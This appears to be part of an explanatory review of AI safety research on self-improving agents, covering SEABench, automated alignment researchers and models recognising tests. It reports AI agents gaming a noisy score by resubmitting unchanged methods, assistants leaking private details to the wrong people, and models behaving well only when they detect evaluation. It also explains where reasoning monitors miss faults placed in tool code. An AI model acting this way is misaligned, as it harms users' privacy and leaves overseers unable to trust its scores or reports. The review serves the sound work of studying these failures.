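*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies personal assistants that learn from feedback. An assistant works through everyday tasks in a simulated workspace containing a fictional person's email, calendar, health records and finances. After each task, it can update its instructions, memory or reusable tools. The feedback covers only whether it completed the task. The researchers then switch off learning and test the assistant on new tasks, alongside a copy that never learned. Every new task can be completed without doing anything unsafe.

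Across three models, learning raised the share of tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The assistants that had learned also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while their unchanged copies failed none.

The zero is largely due to the method, because Das and colleagues used an automatic search that revised the tasks to find cases where the learning assistant failed and its unchanged copy didn't. A fairer comparison counts every version of a test that the search tried. The learning assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24%). Even this comparison favours finding harm, because the search was designed to find it. In 242 cases, only the unchanged copy failed.

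The failures often came from applying a useful habit too widely. For example, an assistant learned to combine details from several sources for one task, then did the same when writing to people who shouldn't have seen those details. Another wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller requested it, when removal should have been the default. Assistants failed most often when they stored a lesson in a tool, on 56% of tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory.

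Das and colleagues also describe earlier work by Shao and colleagues, who found that self-evolving agents can become less safe when they update their weights, tools or memory. That study compared overall safety before and after the updates, so it couldn't show which failures the updates had caused. SEABench's paired copies are better evidence of what the updates caused, although language models judged both safety and causation. Its assistants did office work rather than software development, and had no check to reject a bad update. The results are still relevant to coding agents, which also store tools and instructions and usually get feedback on whether they finished the task.

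### Safety rules that code can check

It would be wrong to conclude that execution has nothing to offer alignment. Many rules of conduct can become ordinary tests:

- **Staying within permissions.** The environment can contain files that the agent has no permission to open, and record any attempt to open them.
- **Reporting truthfully.** A program can compare the agent's claim that all tests passed with the record of what ran. The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine built their detector of invented results on this idea.
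- **Refusing forbidden actions.** A task can offer an easy route through a prohibited action, such as deleting a backup, and fail any agent that takes it.

A gate could run such tests on every new version and reject one that breaks the rules more often than its predecessor, even if it codes better. For some failures, running the code works better than reading the agent's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's reasoning and caught 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changed instructions and 89% of those caused by changed memory, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools. When a tool has been changed, the fault is in its code, and the agent's reasoning can look harmless. A short test that calls the tool without the privacy option and searches its output for private details would catch that fault every time.

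Rare violations are harder to rule out. If an agent breaks a rule in none of 500 independent runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would break the rule about 60 times a day. The tests also cover only rules that someone thought to write down, but emergent misalignment appeared in conversations far removed from the training tasks.

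Employers can't read minds, so they rely on what an employee does in many situations. Conduct tests for models are valuable for the same reason, and a company that only needs an agent to stay out of its payroll system may not care about the agent's deeper aims. But the comparison assumes that a model's behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in another about as well as a person's does. The model that was aligned in ordinary conversation but misaligned when writing Python strings is a reason to doubt this.

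### Improving a model's alignment scores

If alignment failures can be scored automatically, a loop can also try to reduce them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August by Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes agents built to do this. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposes a training method, writes the code and trains a small open model for about 30 minutes. It then submits the trained model to a separate evaluator and uses the score to choose its next method. The study covered ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs).

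Every failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the original model scores 40% and the trained one 70%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agent's overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and 2% on a third scores 0.17, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.34. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero. The evaluator also disqualifies a method if the model becomes clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

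For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. In nearly all cases, it reduced bad behaviour in open-ended audits, where another model stages conversations to provoke such behaviour. Gains from optimising a single benchmark didn't generalise, so using several was important. The improvements were far from complete; in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

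The best automated methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The best automated method was the top result of about 150 attempts, so the winner's curse inflates its score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Some agents deliberately exploited the winner's curse. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the detected cheating attempts became a reported result.

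The experiment closest to self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 chose its best attempt using the same audit, so the 65% may be somewhat too high.

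This is good evidence that a loop can reduce failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which matters because a self-improvement loop would keep training the model. The method also needs a benchmark for every failure it should fix. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguer questions whose answers are hard to check, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. If that happened, developers would be confident in a model that wasn't aligned.

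### When the model recognises the test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. That assumption fails if the model can distinguish the two and behaves differently in each.

Coding scores are less vulnerable than alignment scores to a model recognising that it is being tested. Knowing that a problem comes from a benchmark doesn't help a model factor a 60-digit number, although it may prompt the model to look for a published answer or deliberately underperform. To do well on an alignment test, a model only has to know which behaviour the testers want to see.

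Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, but users see no difference. Since recognising tests is an ability, a loop that makes models more capable could produce this kind of false improvement without anyone intending it.

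The prospect of a human audit made no significant difference to cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment, so not all misconduct depends on being watched. But Dubiński and colleagues showed how much a small cue can matter, even without any sign that the model was thinking about tests. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation, GPT-4o seemed almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. When told to answer in a Python string, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time. Someone who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to try that instruction.

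To guard against false improvement in their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognise an evaluation. A self-improvement loop could include the same check, but it would catch only recognition that shows in what the model writes or does.
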